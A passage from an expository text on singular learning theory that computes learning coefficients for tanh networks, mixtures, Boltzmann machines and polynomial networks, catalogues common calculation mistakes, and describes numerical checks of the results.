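Adding the input $-x_0$ does not change the learning coefficient, because tanh is odd. Adding the input 0 does not change it either, because that input carries no information about the weights. Adding an input with a different nonzero absolute value restores the coefficient to $2/3$.

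More generally, suppose the inputs take $D$ different nonzero absolute values. For any fixed input weights, these inputs impose at most $D$ linear conditions on the output weights, so $\lambda \le D/2$ however many units the network has. With 100 units and $D = 3$, $\lambda$ is at most $3/2$, compared with 5 for a continuous input distribution.

The exact density of a continuous input distribution does not matter. Kurumadani's bound requires certain functions of the input to be linearly independent. He proves this independence for inputs with a positive density near the origin and an analytic, non-polynomial activation function that is zero at zero, provided that the true units' input weights are nonzero and no two are equal or negatives of each other. He notes that discrete inputs need separate treatment.

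### When the true function has hidden units

Now let the true function be $\tanh(x)$ and the model have two units. One unit is redundant, which can happen in two ways.

In the first case, the first unit matches the truth and the second has $a_2 = b_2 = 0$. The first unit's two parameters contribute $1/2$ each, and the second unit's term $a_2^2b_2^2$ contributes another $1/2$, so the local coefficient is $3/2$.

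In the second, both units copy the true one. Write $b_i = 1+\beta_i$ and expand around $b_i = 1$. The error in the function is

$$(a_1+a_2-1)\tanh(x)+(a_1\beta_1+a_2\beta_2)\,x\tanh'(x)+\tfrac12(a_1\beta_1^2+a_2\beta_2^2)\,x^2\tanh''(x)+\dots$$

Near $a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = 0$, the first two coefficients can replace $a_1$ and $\beta_1$ as coordinates. Setting them to zero gives $\beta_1 = -a_2\beta_2/a_1$, which turns the third coefficient into $a_2\beta_2^2/a_1$, and every later one is a multiple of $a_2\beta_2^2$. The local coefficient is therefore

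$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\tfrac14 = \tfrac54 ,$$

which is the global one, whereas half the parameter count is 2. The normal mixture with both means free leads to the same calculation. Its weights always sum to one, which removes the first condition and leaves $3/4$.

Aoyagi proves two general theorems about such cases. The first expresses the local coefficient as a sum over groups of units, where units belong to the same group if their input weights agree up to sign. The second gives the exact value for each group when the network has one input. Kurumadani derives a bound from each of two placements of the spare units, either all switched off or all copying one true unit, and finds that the smaller bound equals Aoyagi's coefficient for tanh.

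The shopping rule shows which placement of the spare units has the smaller coefficient. Each spare unit adds 1 to the budget. If the spare units are switched off, the prices are 1, 3, 5, 7, .... If they copy the true unit and the network has one output, the prices are 2, 3, 4, 5, ..., because the true unit's input weight absorbs the linear condition. The table gives how much the spare units add to $\lambda$.

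| Spare units | Switched off | Copying a true unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| 9 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| 10 | 11/7 | 8/5 |
| 16 | 2 | 13/6 |

Copying gives the smaller coefficient for up to eight spare units. The two options tie at nine, because $1+3+5$ and $2+3+4$ both equal 9, and switching the spare units off gives the smaller coefficient beyond nine. Kurumadani's worked example has a four-unit model and a one-unit true network, and the coefficient is $11/6$ when the three spare units are switched off. Copying gives the smaller value $5/3$, so $11/6$ would be the wrong reference value for the global coefficient.

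Aoyagi's printed rule for the multiplicity is unreliable when the truth is not zero. With one unit in both the model and the truth, the model is regular near each true parameter and $m = 1$, but the rule gives a larger number because it counts ties that do not exist.

### Several inputs and other activation functions

The bound changes with the activation function because it depends on which Taylor coefficients are nonzero. For the swish function $x/(1+e^{-x})$, these have orders 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Two swish units with a zero truth allow a total order of 2, which covers the order-1 term and half of the order-2 term, so the rule gives $\lambda \le \frac{1}{2}(1 + \frac{1}{2}) = 3/4$. The blow-up used for tanh shows that this bound is exact. The generators become $sa'$ and $s^2a_2t(1-t)$. After the substitution $a' = sv$, $s^4$ factors out of the sum of their squares and the Jacobian contributes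 $s^2$, so the ratio is $(2+1)/4 = 3/4$.

With $N$ inputs, each unit adds $N$ to the budget. Each output has one condition for every monomial of a given degree in the inputs, which gives $N$ linear conditions and $N(N+1)(N+2)/6$ cubic ones per output. Fewer exact values are known here. Aoyagi's 2008 paper reports them for any number of inputs and outputs, but for at most two hidden units. *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection* (Aoyagi, 2019) later applied a new blow-up method to the same family.

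Her 2010 overview also gives upper bounds for several inputs and conjectures that they are exact. When there are fewer outputs than inputs and the truth is zero, the bound is half the number of output weights. The conjecture fails for five tanh units with two inputs and one output, where this bound is $5/2$. The budget is 10, two linear conditions cost 2, and the remaining 8 buys $8/3$ cubic conditions. Therefore

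$$\lambda \le \tfrac12\Bigl(2+\tfrac83\Bigr) = \tfrac73 .$$

The volume estimate confirms this value. If all ten input weights are of size $\varepsilon^{1/6}$, the cubic conditions hold up to constants, and the exponent is $10/6+2(1/2-1/6) = 7/3$.

For networks with $N$ inputs and a large number $H$ of hidden units, Watanabe shows that $\lambda$ grows at most like $H^{N/(N+1)}$. The exponent is $1/2$ for one input and $2/3$ for two, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. With more inputs, there are more polynomial conditions on the weights at each degree, so more of them contribute to the bound for a given $H$.

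Watanabe illustrates the bound with a network of 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units. With fixed input weights $\lambda$ is 500,000, and for trained ones he gives an upper bound of about 13,737. But the bound of 13,737 relies on a large-$H$ approximation that needs more than 10,000 units. Without the approximation, the limit is one million, with each linear condition counting once and each cubic condition three times. The 10,000 linear conditions use 10,000 of this limit, and the remaining 990,000 covers 330,000 of the 17 million cubic ones, so the bound is $\frac12\cdot340{,}000 = 170{,}000$. Watanabe's own general bound, before the approximation, gives the same number. The bound of 170,000 still supports his conclusion that training the input weights lowers $\lambda$, but it guarantees a reduction by a factor of only about 2.9, rather than 36.

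### Two models for binary data

A restricted Boltzmann machine is a network of binary units in which every observed unit connects to every hidden one, with no connections within either group. Take $L$ observed units $x_i = \pm1$, one hidden unit $h = \pm1$ and no biases, so that the joint probability is proportional to $\exp(h\sum_iw_ix_i)$. Summing over $h$ and writing $d_i = \tanh w_i$ gives

$$p(x) = 2^{-L}\Bigl(1+\sum_{i<j}d_id_j\,x_ix_j+\dots\Bigr),$$

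where the omitted terms contain products of four or more of the $d_i$. If the true distribution is uniform, the products $d_id_j$ generate the ideal, and $K$ is comparable to

$$\sum_{i<j}d_i^2d_j^2 .$$

This is the singular part of the one-factor model, so $\lambda = L/4$ and $m = 1$ for $L \ge 3$. For $L = 2$, the singular part is $d_1^2d_2^2$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. Aoyagi's 2010 overview extends the result to $J$ hidden units with $J < L$. For a uniform truth, $\lambda = LJ/4$, half the regular value.

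The other model, from Kurumadani's work on semi-regular models, mixes two coins. It picks one of them with probability $1/2$, tosses it twice and records the number of heads. The coins' probabilities of heads are $\frac12+\theta_1-\theta_2$ and $\frac12+\theta_2$, and the true distribution comes from a fair coin. Changing $\theta_1$ shifts the average number of heads. Changing $\theta_2$ alone moves the two coins in opposite directions, which leaves the average unchanged and alters the probabilities only to second order. The divergence begins with

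$$K = \theta_1^2+8\theta_2^4+\dots,$$

so $\lambda = 1/2+1/4 = 3/4$.

### Powers, cusps and nodes

If the activation function is a power $z^r$ with $r \ge 2$, as in the polynomial networks with repeated weights, a single unit computes $f(x) = ba^rx^r$. As shown earlier, its coefficient is $1/(2r)$ for a zero truth and $1/2$ for any other. The exact area of the unit square where $a^{2r}b^2 < \varepsilon$ confirms the $1/(2r)$ and gives $m = 1$:

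$$V(\varepsilon) = \frac{r\,\varepsilon^{1/(2r)}-\sqrt\varepsilon}{r-1} .$$

The functions in this model form a line, with one point for each coefficient of $x^r$, so the set of functions has no singular points. But the map from parameters to functions has derivative $(rba^{r-1},\,a^r)$, whose rank drops from 1 where $a \neq 0$ to 0 where $a = 0$. Graziani uses this example to show that $\lambda$ can drop even where the set of functions is smooth.

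The reverse can also happen. An example is a pair of normal models, each with one parameter and a two-dimensional mean, where the true mean is zero in both.

- The mean $(w^2-1,\; w^3-w)$ traces a curve that crosses itself at the origin, once at $w = 1$ and once at $w = -1$. Such a crossing is a node. Here $K = \frac12(w^2-1)^2(1+w^2)$, and $\lambda = 1/2$, as at every other point of the curve.
- The mean $(w^2,\; w^3)$ traces a curve with a sharp point, or cusp, at the origin, where the derivative of the map vanishes. Here $K = \frac12(w^4+w^6)$, and $\lambda = 1/4$.

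Graziani proves the corresponding statement for polynomial networks. Let $d$ be the number of parameters minus the number of dimensions of rescaling symmetry, and suppose that the parameter-to-function map reaches rank $d$ somewhere. The theorem excludes true functions that come from degenerate parameters, or are limits of such functions. If the rank is $d$ at every true parameter in the domain, then $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$, even where the set of functions crosses itself. If the rank drops to $\rho < d$ at some true parameter in the interior, then

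$$\lambda \le \frac{d+\rho}{4} < \frac d2 .$$

The cusp above attains this bound, with $d = 1$ and $\rho = 0$.

The first part holds because, where the rank is constant, smooth changes of coordinates on both sides turn the map into a projection onto $d$ coordinates, so $K$ is comparable to a sum of $d$ squares. The branches that meet at a node come from different parameters, and near each parameter $K$ depends only on that parameter's branch. The global coefficient is the minimum of the local ones. In Graziani's example, $d = 8$ and three separate families of parameters produce the true function, all with full rank, so $\lambda = 4$, as for a typical function in the model.

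The theorem excludes degenerate parameters, such as the origin in the model $y = abx$. The rescaling $a \to ca$, $b \to b/c$ leaves the origin fixed, so the symmetry removes no dimension there. The rank drops from 1 to 0 at the origin, but $\lambda$ is $1/2$ for every true slope, and only the multiplicity changes. The domain must also be compact, since otherwise a branch could approach the true function as its parameters go to infinity. If the rank drops only on the boundary of the domain, $\lambda$ depends on the boundary's shape.

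## Mistakes that give a wrong coefficient

A wrong learning coefficient is usually a plausible-looking fraction, and it is often the right answer for a slightly different model or convention. Nobody seems to have studied which errors learners make most often. This section covers errors that the definitions and exercises guard against, along with a few slips and questions from public discussions.

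### A factor of two

In the regression $y = abx$ with a true slope of zero, the prediction error is proportional to $ab$. Someone who computes the threshold of $ab$ itself gets

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 (ab)^z\,da\,db = \frac{1}{(z+1)^2},$$

and reads off a coefficient of 1. The integral is correct, but it describes the volume where $ab < \varepsilon$. The divergence is proportional to $a^2b^2$, and squaring a function halves its threshold, so $\lambda = 1/2$. The multiplicity is 2 either way.

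The same mistake is easy to make with ideals, because Lin defines the threshold of an ideal so that it equals $2\lambda$. In his nine-parameter model of schizophrenic patients, the ideal's threshold is 7. Reporting 7 instead of $7/2$ would make this singular model look more complex than a regular nine-parameter model, which has $\lambda = 9/2$.

You can't see the error in a drawing of the true parameters. A commenter on *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* points out that $xy$ and $x^2y^2$ have the same zeros but behave differently near them. The gradient of $x^2y^2$ vanishes at every zero, while the gradient of $xy$ vanishes only at the origin.

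Another exchange under the same post involves the factor of two directly. A reader who had worked through a volume formula by hand questioned it, and Carroll replied with a correction:

$$\lambda = 2\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{\log\bigl(V(c\varepsilon)/V(\varepsilon)\bigr)}{\log c},$$

with $c$ here in place of his $a$. For $K = w^2$, the volume is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $c = 4$ doubles it. The fraction is then $\log2/\log4 = 1/2$, and the formula gives 1. This is the effective dimension $2\lambda$, so the left-hand side should be $2\lambda$ as well.

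Another mistake is to apply the complex definition of the threshold to real parameters, which halves every threshold. Aoyagi defines the threshold of $f$ as the largest $c$ up to which $|f|^{-c}$ is locally integrable over the real numbers, or locally square-integrable over the complex numbers. If the square-integrable condition is used for real $a$ and $b$, the threshold of $a^2b^2$ comes out as $1/4$ instead of $1/2$.

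### Substitutions that change volumes

The function $x^2+y^2$ has coefficient 1, but omitting the Jacobian factor $r$ when changing to polar coordinates gives $1/2$, because the function becomes $r^2$, the square of one parameter. The value $1/2$ would be correct for a prior uniform in $r$ and $\theta$, but the density of that prior in $x$ and $y$ is proportional to $1/r$, which is infinite at the true parameter.

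One reader of Carroll's post asked which map puts $w_1^2+w_2^2$ into the form given by Hironaka's theorem. The blow-up of the origin does this, with a Jacobian factor in each of its two charts.

A missing Jacobian factor is harder to notice when the result still looks reasonable. Suppose we blow up the origin for $a^2b^2$, even though it is already a monomial. Substituting $a = u$ and $b = uv$ gives $u^4v^2$ with Jacobian factor $|u|$. The ratios are $2/4$ and $1/2$, so $\lambda$ and $m$ are unchanged, as they must be. Without the Jacobian factor, the ratio for $u$ would be $1/4$, and so would $\lambda$. So an easy way to check the bookkeeping is to do an unnecessary blow-up of a function whose coefficient is known.

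The cubic normal model invites a related error. With a true mean of zero, $K = \frac12w^6$, and substituting $u = w^3$ gives $\frac12u^2$ and a coefficient of $1/2$. The correct value is $1/6$. Because the cube root has infinite slope at zero, the substitution works only if we keep its Jacobian factor:

$$dw = \tfrac13|u|^{-2/3}du, \qquad \lambda = \frac{-\frac23+1}{2} = \frac16 .$$

An exercise in Furman's *Singular learning theory* prepares learners for this. They explain why one of the listed maps isn't a smooth invertible change of variables before proving that such changes preserve $\lambda$.

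This mistake can be harder to see with more parameters. For $K = a^2b^4$, replacing $a$ with $u = ab^2$ gives $u^2$ and a coefficient of $1/2$, but the correct value is $1/4$. The derivative of $u$ with respect to $a$ is $b^2$, which vanishes on the line $b = 0$, where the smallest local coefficient occurs. A function can replace a parameter near a point only if its derivative with respect to that parameter is nonzero there. In Watanabe's Example 3.18, $c' = ab + c$ can replace $c$ because its derivative with respect to $c$ is always 1, but it can't replace $a$ at the origin, where its derivative with respect to $a$ is 0.

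### Terms that look negligible

For $K = w_1^2+w_2^4$, the Hessian at the origin has one nonzero eigenvalue, so counting $1/2$ for each nonzero eigenvalue gives $\lambda = 1/2$. The correct value is $3/4$, because the quartic term contributes another $1/4$. Counting this way ignores the effect of $w_2$ on the distribution, and the same error gives $\lambda = 0$ for the cubic model at zero.

Furman asks learners to construct two models with the same Fisher information rank but different coefficients. Replacing $w_2^4$ with $w_2^6$ gives such a pair, since the rank is still 1 but $\lambda$ becomes $1/2+1/6 = 2/3$.

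Treating a small eigenvalue as zero causes the opposite error. In a comment under his post, Carroll compares $\frac1{10}w^2$ with $w^4$. More generally, $\kappa w^2 < \varepsilon$ on an interval of length $2\sqrt{\varepsilon/\kappa}$, and $w^4 < \varepsilon$ on one of length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$. The lengths are equal at $\varepsilon = \kappa^2$. For smaller $\varepsilon$, the quartic's interval is longer, however small $\kappa$ is. A small $\kappa$ changes the constant in the volume law, but $\lambda$ is still $1/2$.

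Higher-order terms can matter even when the lower-order ones are not zero. Example 3.18 has

$$K = (ab+c)^2+3a^2b^4 .$$

Dropping the last term because it has degree 6, while the others have degree at most 4, gives $1/2$ instead of $3/4$. The remaining terms sum to the square of the coordinate $c' = ab+c$, which vanishes on the surface $c = -ab$, so only the dropped term is left there. A clear warning of the mistake is that the truncation changes the set of true parameters from two crossing lines to a surface.

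For two tanh units and a true function of zero, keeping only the linear part of tanh leaves $(a_1b_1+a_2b_2)^2$, which has coefficient $1/2$ instead of the correct $2/3$.

Dropping a term that can be negative may instead raise the value. For a normal model with mean $y-x^2$ and a true mean of zero,

$$K \propto (y-x^2)^2 = y^2-2x^2y+x^4 .$$

Without the cross term, the coefficient would be $1/2+1/4 = 3/4$. The correct value is $1/2$, because $y-x^2$ can serve as a coordinate.

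To truncate safely, we can work with the generators of the ideal and drop a term from a generator if the term is a combination of the generators with coefficients that vanish at the point. This follows from Nakayama's lemma. For one tanh unit near $b = 0$, the cubic term $ab^3$ is $b^2$ times the linear term $ab$, so we can drop it. In Example 3.18, the generators are $ab+c$ and $ab^2$, and $ab^2$ is not a multiple of $ab+c$, so we have to keep it.

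### Complex thresholds

Much of the algebraic geometry literature uses complex parameters, which can give different thresholds from real parameters. For $K = x^2+y^2+z^2$, the complex threshold is 1, while the learning coefficient is $3/2$.

Over the real numbers, $K$ vanishes only at the origin. In spherical coordinates, the integral of $K^{-c}$ is proportional to

$$\int_0^1 \rho^{-2c}\,\rho^2\,d\rho,$$

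which is finite for $c < 3/2$. Over the complex numbers, the terms can cancel, as they do at $(1, i, 0)$, and $K$ vanishes along a whole surface. Away from the origin, $K$ itself can serve as a complex coordinate near that surface. The integral of $|K|^{-2c}$ over a disc in the complex plane is finite only for $c < 1$.

The same cancellation limits every complex threshold to at most 1. Aoyagi says that complex thresholds are "less than 1", but a single coordinate has threshold exactly 1. A regular model with more than two parameters has a coefficient above 1. The complex threshold is never larger than the real one, though it can be smaller, because the complex calculation includes all the ratios of the real one and possibly more.

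The Bernstein–Sato polynomial, whose largest root gives the complex threshold, shows both values in this example. Applying the sum of the second derivatives to a power of $K$ gives

$$\Delta K^{s+1} = 4(s+1)\bigl(s+\tfrac32\bigr)K^s .$$

The roots are $-1$ and $-3/2$. The largest gives the complex threshold, and the other gives the learning coefficient.

The real and complex values of $\lambda$ can agree even when the multiplicities $m$ differ. For $x^2+y^2$, $\lambda$ is 1 in both cases, but the real multiplicity is 1 and the complex multiplicity is 2, because over the complex numbers the function factors into $(x+iy)(x-iy)$, whose zeros are two crossing lines.

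Using the ideal avoids the problem in some cases. Lin's formula for the complex threshold of an ideal uses $|f_i|^2$ in place of $f_i^2$, so the terms from different generators cannot cancel. The ideal generated by $x$, $y$ and $z$ has complex threshold 3, and half of that is the correct $3/2$. Terms within a single generator can still cancel. For example, a normal model with mean $x^2+y^2+z^2$ and a true mean of zero has $\lambda = 3/4$, but half the complex threshold is $1/2$.

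### Missing points and charts

The learning coefficient is a minimum over charts and over true parameters, so omitting some of either can make the computed value too large but never too small.

For $w_1^2+w_2^4$, the blow-up $w_1 = u$, $w_2 = uv$ gives

$$u^2(1+u^2v^4), \qquad \text{Jacobian factor } |u| .$$

This chart needs no further blow-up, and its only ratio is 1, so stopping here would give $\lambda = 1$. In the other chart, $w_1 = st$ and $w_2 = t$, the function becomes $t^2(s^2+t^2)$ with Jacobian factor $|t|$. This chart needs another blow-up, which factors out a fourth power and raises the Jacobian exponent to 2. The resulting ratio is $(2+1)/4 = 3/4$, which is the correct value of $\lambda$.

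Calculating the coefficient at a typical true parameter can also give the wrong value. For $K = x^2y^2(x+y)^2$, the local coefficient is $1/2$ at every true parameter except the origin, where the three lines meet and it is $1/3$. Kurumadani developed a bound for such crossings partly because an earlier formula, valid only at non-singular points, gave values far from the known ones in some networks. An incomplete calculation at the most degenerate-looking point can be wrong too. In the $2\times2$ linear network with a zero truth, the ratio from one blow-up of the origin is 2, but the coefficient is $3/2$.

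It also helps to substitute each supposed true parameter into $K$ before computing anything there. Another reader of Carroll's post asked whether one of its singularities should be at a different point.

### True parameters on the boundary

The monomial rule assumes that the parameters fill a whole neighbourhood of the true one, or at least a corner bounded by the coordinate axes. The triangle $0 \le a \le b \le 1$ in Lin's boundary example is neither. Applying the rule to $K = a^2b^4$ while ignoring the constraint $a \le b$ gives $1/4$ instead of the correct $1/3$.

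A boundary can even raise $\lambda$ above half the parameter count. Suppose a coin never lands heads, and the model's one parameter is the probability $w$ of heads, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Since different values of $w$ give different distributions, we might expect $\lambda = 1/2$. But the divergence is

$$K(w) = -\log(1-w) \approx w,$$

which is linear, so $V(\varepsilon) \approx \varepsilon$ and $\lambda = 1$. The free energy confirms this. After $n$ tails, the probability of the data is $\int_0^1(1-w)^n\,dw = 1/(n+1)$, and minus its logarithm is $\log(n+1)$. Lin excludes this case by assuming that every outcome has positive probability under the truth.

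Many boundaries don't change $\lambda$. Cutting off part of a neighbourhood can only raise the local coefficient or leave it unchanged, so boundary points have no effect if the smallest local coefficient occurs at an interior point. Graziani notes that polynomial networks on a bounded domain always have true parameters on the boundary, because rescaling the weights moves a true parameter until it reaches the edge. For example, in the model $y = abx$ with a nonzero true slope, the hyperbola of true parameters reaches the edge of the square. Its interior points have coefficient $1/2$, so the endpoints don't change $\lambda$.

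Restrictions that remove a symmetry also leave the coefficient unchanged. If the prior is symmetric, ordering two interchangeable hidden units halves every volume, because the discarded half of the parameter space is a copy of the half that remains. The constraint $a \le b$ does matter for $a^2b^4$, because exchanging $a$ and $b$ changes the function.

### Bounds from the Fisher information

The bounds from the rank $r$ of the Fisher information matrix catch many of these errors quickly. At a true parameter in the interior of $W$, where the prior is positive, the local coefficient satisfies

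$$\frac r2 \le \lambda \le \frac{d+r}{4} .$$

In a regression model, $r$ is the number of linearly independent functions of the input among the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters.

A standard extension of the Morse lemma shows when the lower bound is exact. In suitable coordinates,

$$K = x_1^2+\dots+x_r^2+g(x_{r+1},\dots,x_d),$$

where $g$ is never negative and has no terms below order 4. By the sum rule, $\lambda$ is $r/2$ plus the coefficient of $g$, which is positive unless $g$ is zero everywhere near the point. So $\lambda = r/2$ only if the true parameters there form a smooth surface of dimension $d-r$, and in that case it always holds.

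| $K$ | Mistake | Wrong $\lambda$ | Correct $\lambda$ | $r$ | $d$ | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2b^2$ | threshold of $ab$ | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| $x^2+y^2$ | no Jacobian factor | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | exactly 1 |
| $w^6$ | $u = w^3$ as a coordinate | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1/4 |
| $w_1^2+w_2^4$ | Hessian count | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 to 3/4 |
| $w_1^2+w_2^4$ | first chart only | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 to 3/4 |
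| $(ab+c)^2+3a^2b^4$ | last term dropped | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 3 | 1/2 to 1 |
| $x^2+y^2+z^2$ | complex threshold | 1 | 3/2 | 3 | 3 | exactly 3/2 |
| $a^2b^4$ with $a \le b$ | boundary ignored | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 | 2 | at least 0 |

Five of the eight wrong values fall outside the allowed range. The Hessian count and the dropped term both give $r/2$, which the condition for equality rules out. For $w_1^2+w_2^4$, equality would require the true parameters to form a curve, but the origin is the only true parameter. For Example 3.18, it would require them to form a surface near the origin, but they form two crossing lines.

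Checking a coefficient against the bounds does not detect the boundary error. The lower bound still holds on a boundary, since removing parameter values cannot lower the coefficient, but the upper bound can fail, as it does for the coin. A prior that vanishes at the truth has the same effect. The check also misses some errors at interior points, such as the value $1/4$ obtained for $a^2b^2$ when the Jacobian factor is left out of a blow-up.

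The bounds are most useful for catching errors by a factor of two. If $r > d/3$, the upper bound is less than twice the lower bound, so doubling or halving the correct value always puts it outside the range.

Checking a global coefficient against the rank at a typical true parameter, instead of the smallest rank among all true parameters, can rule out the correct value. For $x^2y^2(x+y)^2$, the rank is 1 at every true parameter except the origin. A rank of 1 gives a lower bound of $1/2$, which excludes the correct value, $1/3$. The rank at the origin is 0, which allows values from 0 to $1/2$.

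## Checking a result by numerical integration

The bounds from the Fisher information rank don't rule out some wrong values, such as 1/4 for $a^2b^2$. When a model has two to four parameters, a computer can test such a value directly, because $K$ is a known function and each definition of $\lambda$ involves an integral that depends on $K$.

### Three checks

The first check uses the volume law. Furman's *Singular learning theory* sets it as an exercise for the cubic normal model, where learners compute $V(\varepsilon)$ numerically and plot $\log V$ against $\log\varepsilon$. The slope should approach $\lambda$. With random sampling, the whole program is

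```
draw w_1, ..., w_N from the prior
V(ε)  = (number of i with K(w_i) < ε) / N
slope = log( V(ε) / V(ε/10) ) / log 10
```

Ganev uses steps of a factor $e$ instead of 10. To get a local coefficient, he counts only the connected piece of the region that contains the point of interest.

The second check replaces the sharp cut-off at $\varepsilon$ with a smooth one. The integral $Z(t) = \int e^{-tK}\varphi\,dw$ decays like $t^{-\lambda}(\log t)^{m-1}$, and in low dimensions we can compute it by quadrature, as a weighted sum over grid points:

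```
choose grid points w_i with weights q_i (cell volume times prior density)
Z(t)  = sum of q_i * exp(-t * K(w_i))
decay = log( Z(t) / Z(10 t) ) / log 10
```

Sampling randomly from the prior works less well here, because at large $t$ only a small fraction of the draws contribute to the sum. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) repeats a general warning that Monte Carlo estimates of such integrals tend to have high variance.

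The third check needs only one value of $t$. Differentiating $\log Z$ gives

$$t\,\mathbb{E}_t[K] = -\frac{d\log Z}{d\log t},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average under the density proportional to $e^{-tK}\varphi$. If $Z$ decays like $t^{-\lambda}$, the right-hand side tends to $\lambda$. The same grid provides this average:

```
p_i     = q_i * exp(-t * K(w_i))
reading = t * sum(p_i * K(w_i)) / sum(p_i)
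```

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, interpret $\lambda$ physically. If $K$ is an energy and $1/t$ a temperature, the average energy is about $\lambda$ times the temperature, so $\lambda$ is the specific heat at low temperature.

A uniform grid is inefficient for the second and third checks. For $a^2b^2$ at $t = 10^8$, the integrand is concentrated in strips about $10^{-4}$ wide along the axes, so a uniform grid needs well over $10^8$ points. Substituting $a = e^{-y_1}$ and $b = e^{-y_2}$ spreads the strips out, and a grid with step 0.1 for $y_1$ and $y_2$ between 0 and 20 has only 40,000 points.

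*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) uses essentially this substitution to prove a lemma about monomials. By the lemma, $V(\varepsilon)$ lies between two constant multiples of $\varepsilon^\lambda(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$ for small $\varepsilon$, and the same law with $\varepsilon = 1/t$ bounds $Z(t)$ from above. The two constants can differ, so the lemma does not determine the slope at any particular $\varepsilon$. When $m = 1$, though, the error in the slope averaged over a range of $\varepsilon$ shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of decades in the range.

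### Why the slope for a²b² is too small

On the unit square with a flat prior, $a^2b^2$ has $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. Its exact area formula gives the local slope

$$\frac{d\log V}{d\log\varepsilon} = \frac12 - \frac{1}{2+\log(1/\varepsilon)} .$$

The correction falls only as fast as the logarithm grows. To bring the slope up to 0.49, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about $3\times10^{-43}$.

The third check has almost the same error. The derivative of the area is $V'(s) = \log(1/s)/(4\sqrt s)$, and substituting $x = ts$ gives

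$$Z(t) = \int_0^1 e^{-ts}\,\frac{\log(1/s)}{4\sqrt s}\,ds \approx \frac{1}{4\sqrt t}\int_0^\infty e^{-x}x^{-1/2}\,(\log t-\log x)\,dx .$$

Extending the range to infinity adds an error that is exponentially small in $t$. The integral of $e^{-x}x^{-1/2}$ is $\sqrt\pi$, and with an extra factor $\log x$ it is $-\sqrt\pi\,(\gamma+2\log2)$, where $\gamma = 0.577\ldots$ is Euler's constant. Since $\gamma+2\log2 \approx 1.96$,

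$$Z(t) \approx \frac{\sqrt\pi}{4}\,\frac{\log t+1.96}{\sqrt t}, \qquad t\,\mathbb{E}_t[K] \approx \frac12-\frac{1}{\log t+1.96} .$$

The table compares this model with $a^2b^4$, which has $\lambda = 1/4$ and no logarithm.

| $\varepsilon = 1/t$ | $a^2b^2$: slope of $\log V$ | $a^2b^2$: $t\,\mathbb{E}_t[K]$ | $a^2b^4$: slope of $\log V$ | $a^2b^4$: $t\,\mathbb{E}_t[K]$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.349 | 0.348 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
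| $10^{-4}$ | 0.411 | 0.411 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.451 | 0.451 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The close agreement between the first and third checks is therefore not evidence that either is near its limit. Someone who saw 0.41 twice might look for a nearby fraction, such as 5/12, and reject the correct value, 1/2.

The spread of $K$ shows whether the value is still moving. Imai estimates $\lambda$ from $t^2$ times a variance instead of $t$ times a mean. For a known $K$, the variance comes from the same grid, and

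$$t\,\mathbb{E}_t[K]-t^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t[K] = \frac{d}{d\log t}\bigl(t\,\mathbb{E}_t[K]\bigr) .$$

For $a^2b^2$ at $t = 10^4$, the difference is 0.008, so multiplying $t$ by $e$ would add about 0.008 to the third check's result.

The same correction affects estimates from data. Furman and Lau's formula uses $t = n/\log n$ for $n$ samples. For a million samples, $t$ is about 72,000 and the average for $a^2b^2$ is 0.424, even with the exact $K$ and no sampling error. Multiplying the average by $\log n$ makes the correction approach a constant, because $(\log n)/(\log t+1.96)$ tends to 1. This fits the expansions in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019). There, the log marginal likelihood contains $(m-1)\log\log n$, but the expected value of Watanabe's criterion, which is an average at this temperature, has only a bounded remainder after $\lambda\log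 n$.

### Fitting both numbers

Including $m$ in the fit removes most of the error. We fit

$$\log V = \lambda\log\varepsilon+(m-1)\log\log(1/\varepsilon)+\text{constant}$$

to the exact areas for $a^2b^2$ at $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-8}$. A straight line through the first and last points has slope 0.435. The three-parameter fit gives $\lambda = 0.491$ and $m = 1.75$, which suggests the correct pair, 1/2 and 2.

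The remaining error arises because a double pole contributes $\varepsilon^\lambda(A+B\log 1/\varepsilon)$ and the fit leaves out the constant $A$. We can test this form without fitting anything by using the candidate value $\lambda = 1/2$ from a hand calculation. The ratio $V/\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 5.61, 7.91 and 10.21 at the three values of $\varepsilon$. It rises by 2.30 each time, so it is linear in $\log 1/\varepsilon$, as it should be for $m = 2$, whereas for $m = 1$ it would level off.

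But the three-parameter fit can also find a logarithm that isn't there. For $K = a^2b^4c^6$ on the unit cube, Ganev's general formula for monomials with distinct exponents gives

$$V(\varepsilon) = \tfrac92\,\varepsilon^{1/6}-4\,\varepsilon^{1/4}+\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^{1/2},$$

so $\lambda = 1/6$ and $m = 1$. The second term is smaller than the first only by a factor proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/12}$, and at $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ the local slope is still 0.147. Fitting the same three values of $\varepsilon$ gives $\lambda = 0.183$ and $m = 1.67$. Rounding $m$ to 2 would be wrong here, although rounding 1.75 was right for $a^2b^2$. The two cases separate only at much smaller $\varepsilon$. Around $10^{-20}$, the fitted multiplicities are 1.92 for $a^2b^2$ and 1.30 for $a^2b^4c^6$.

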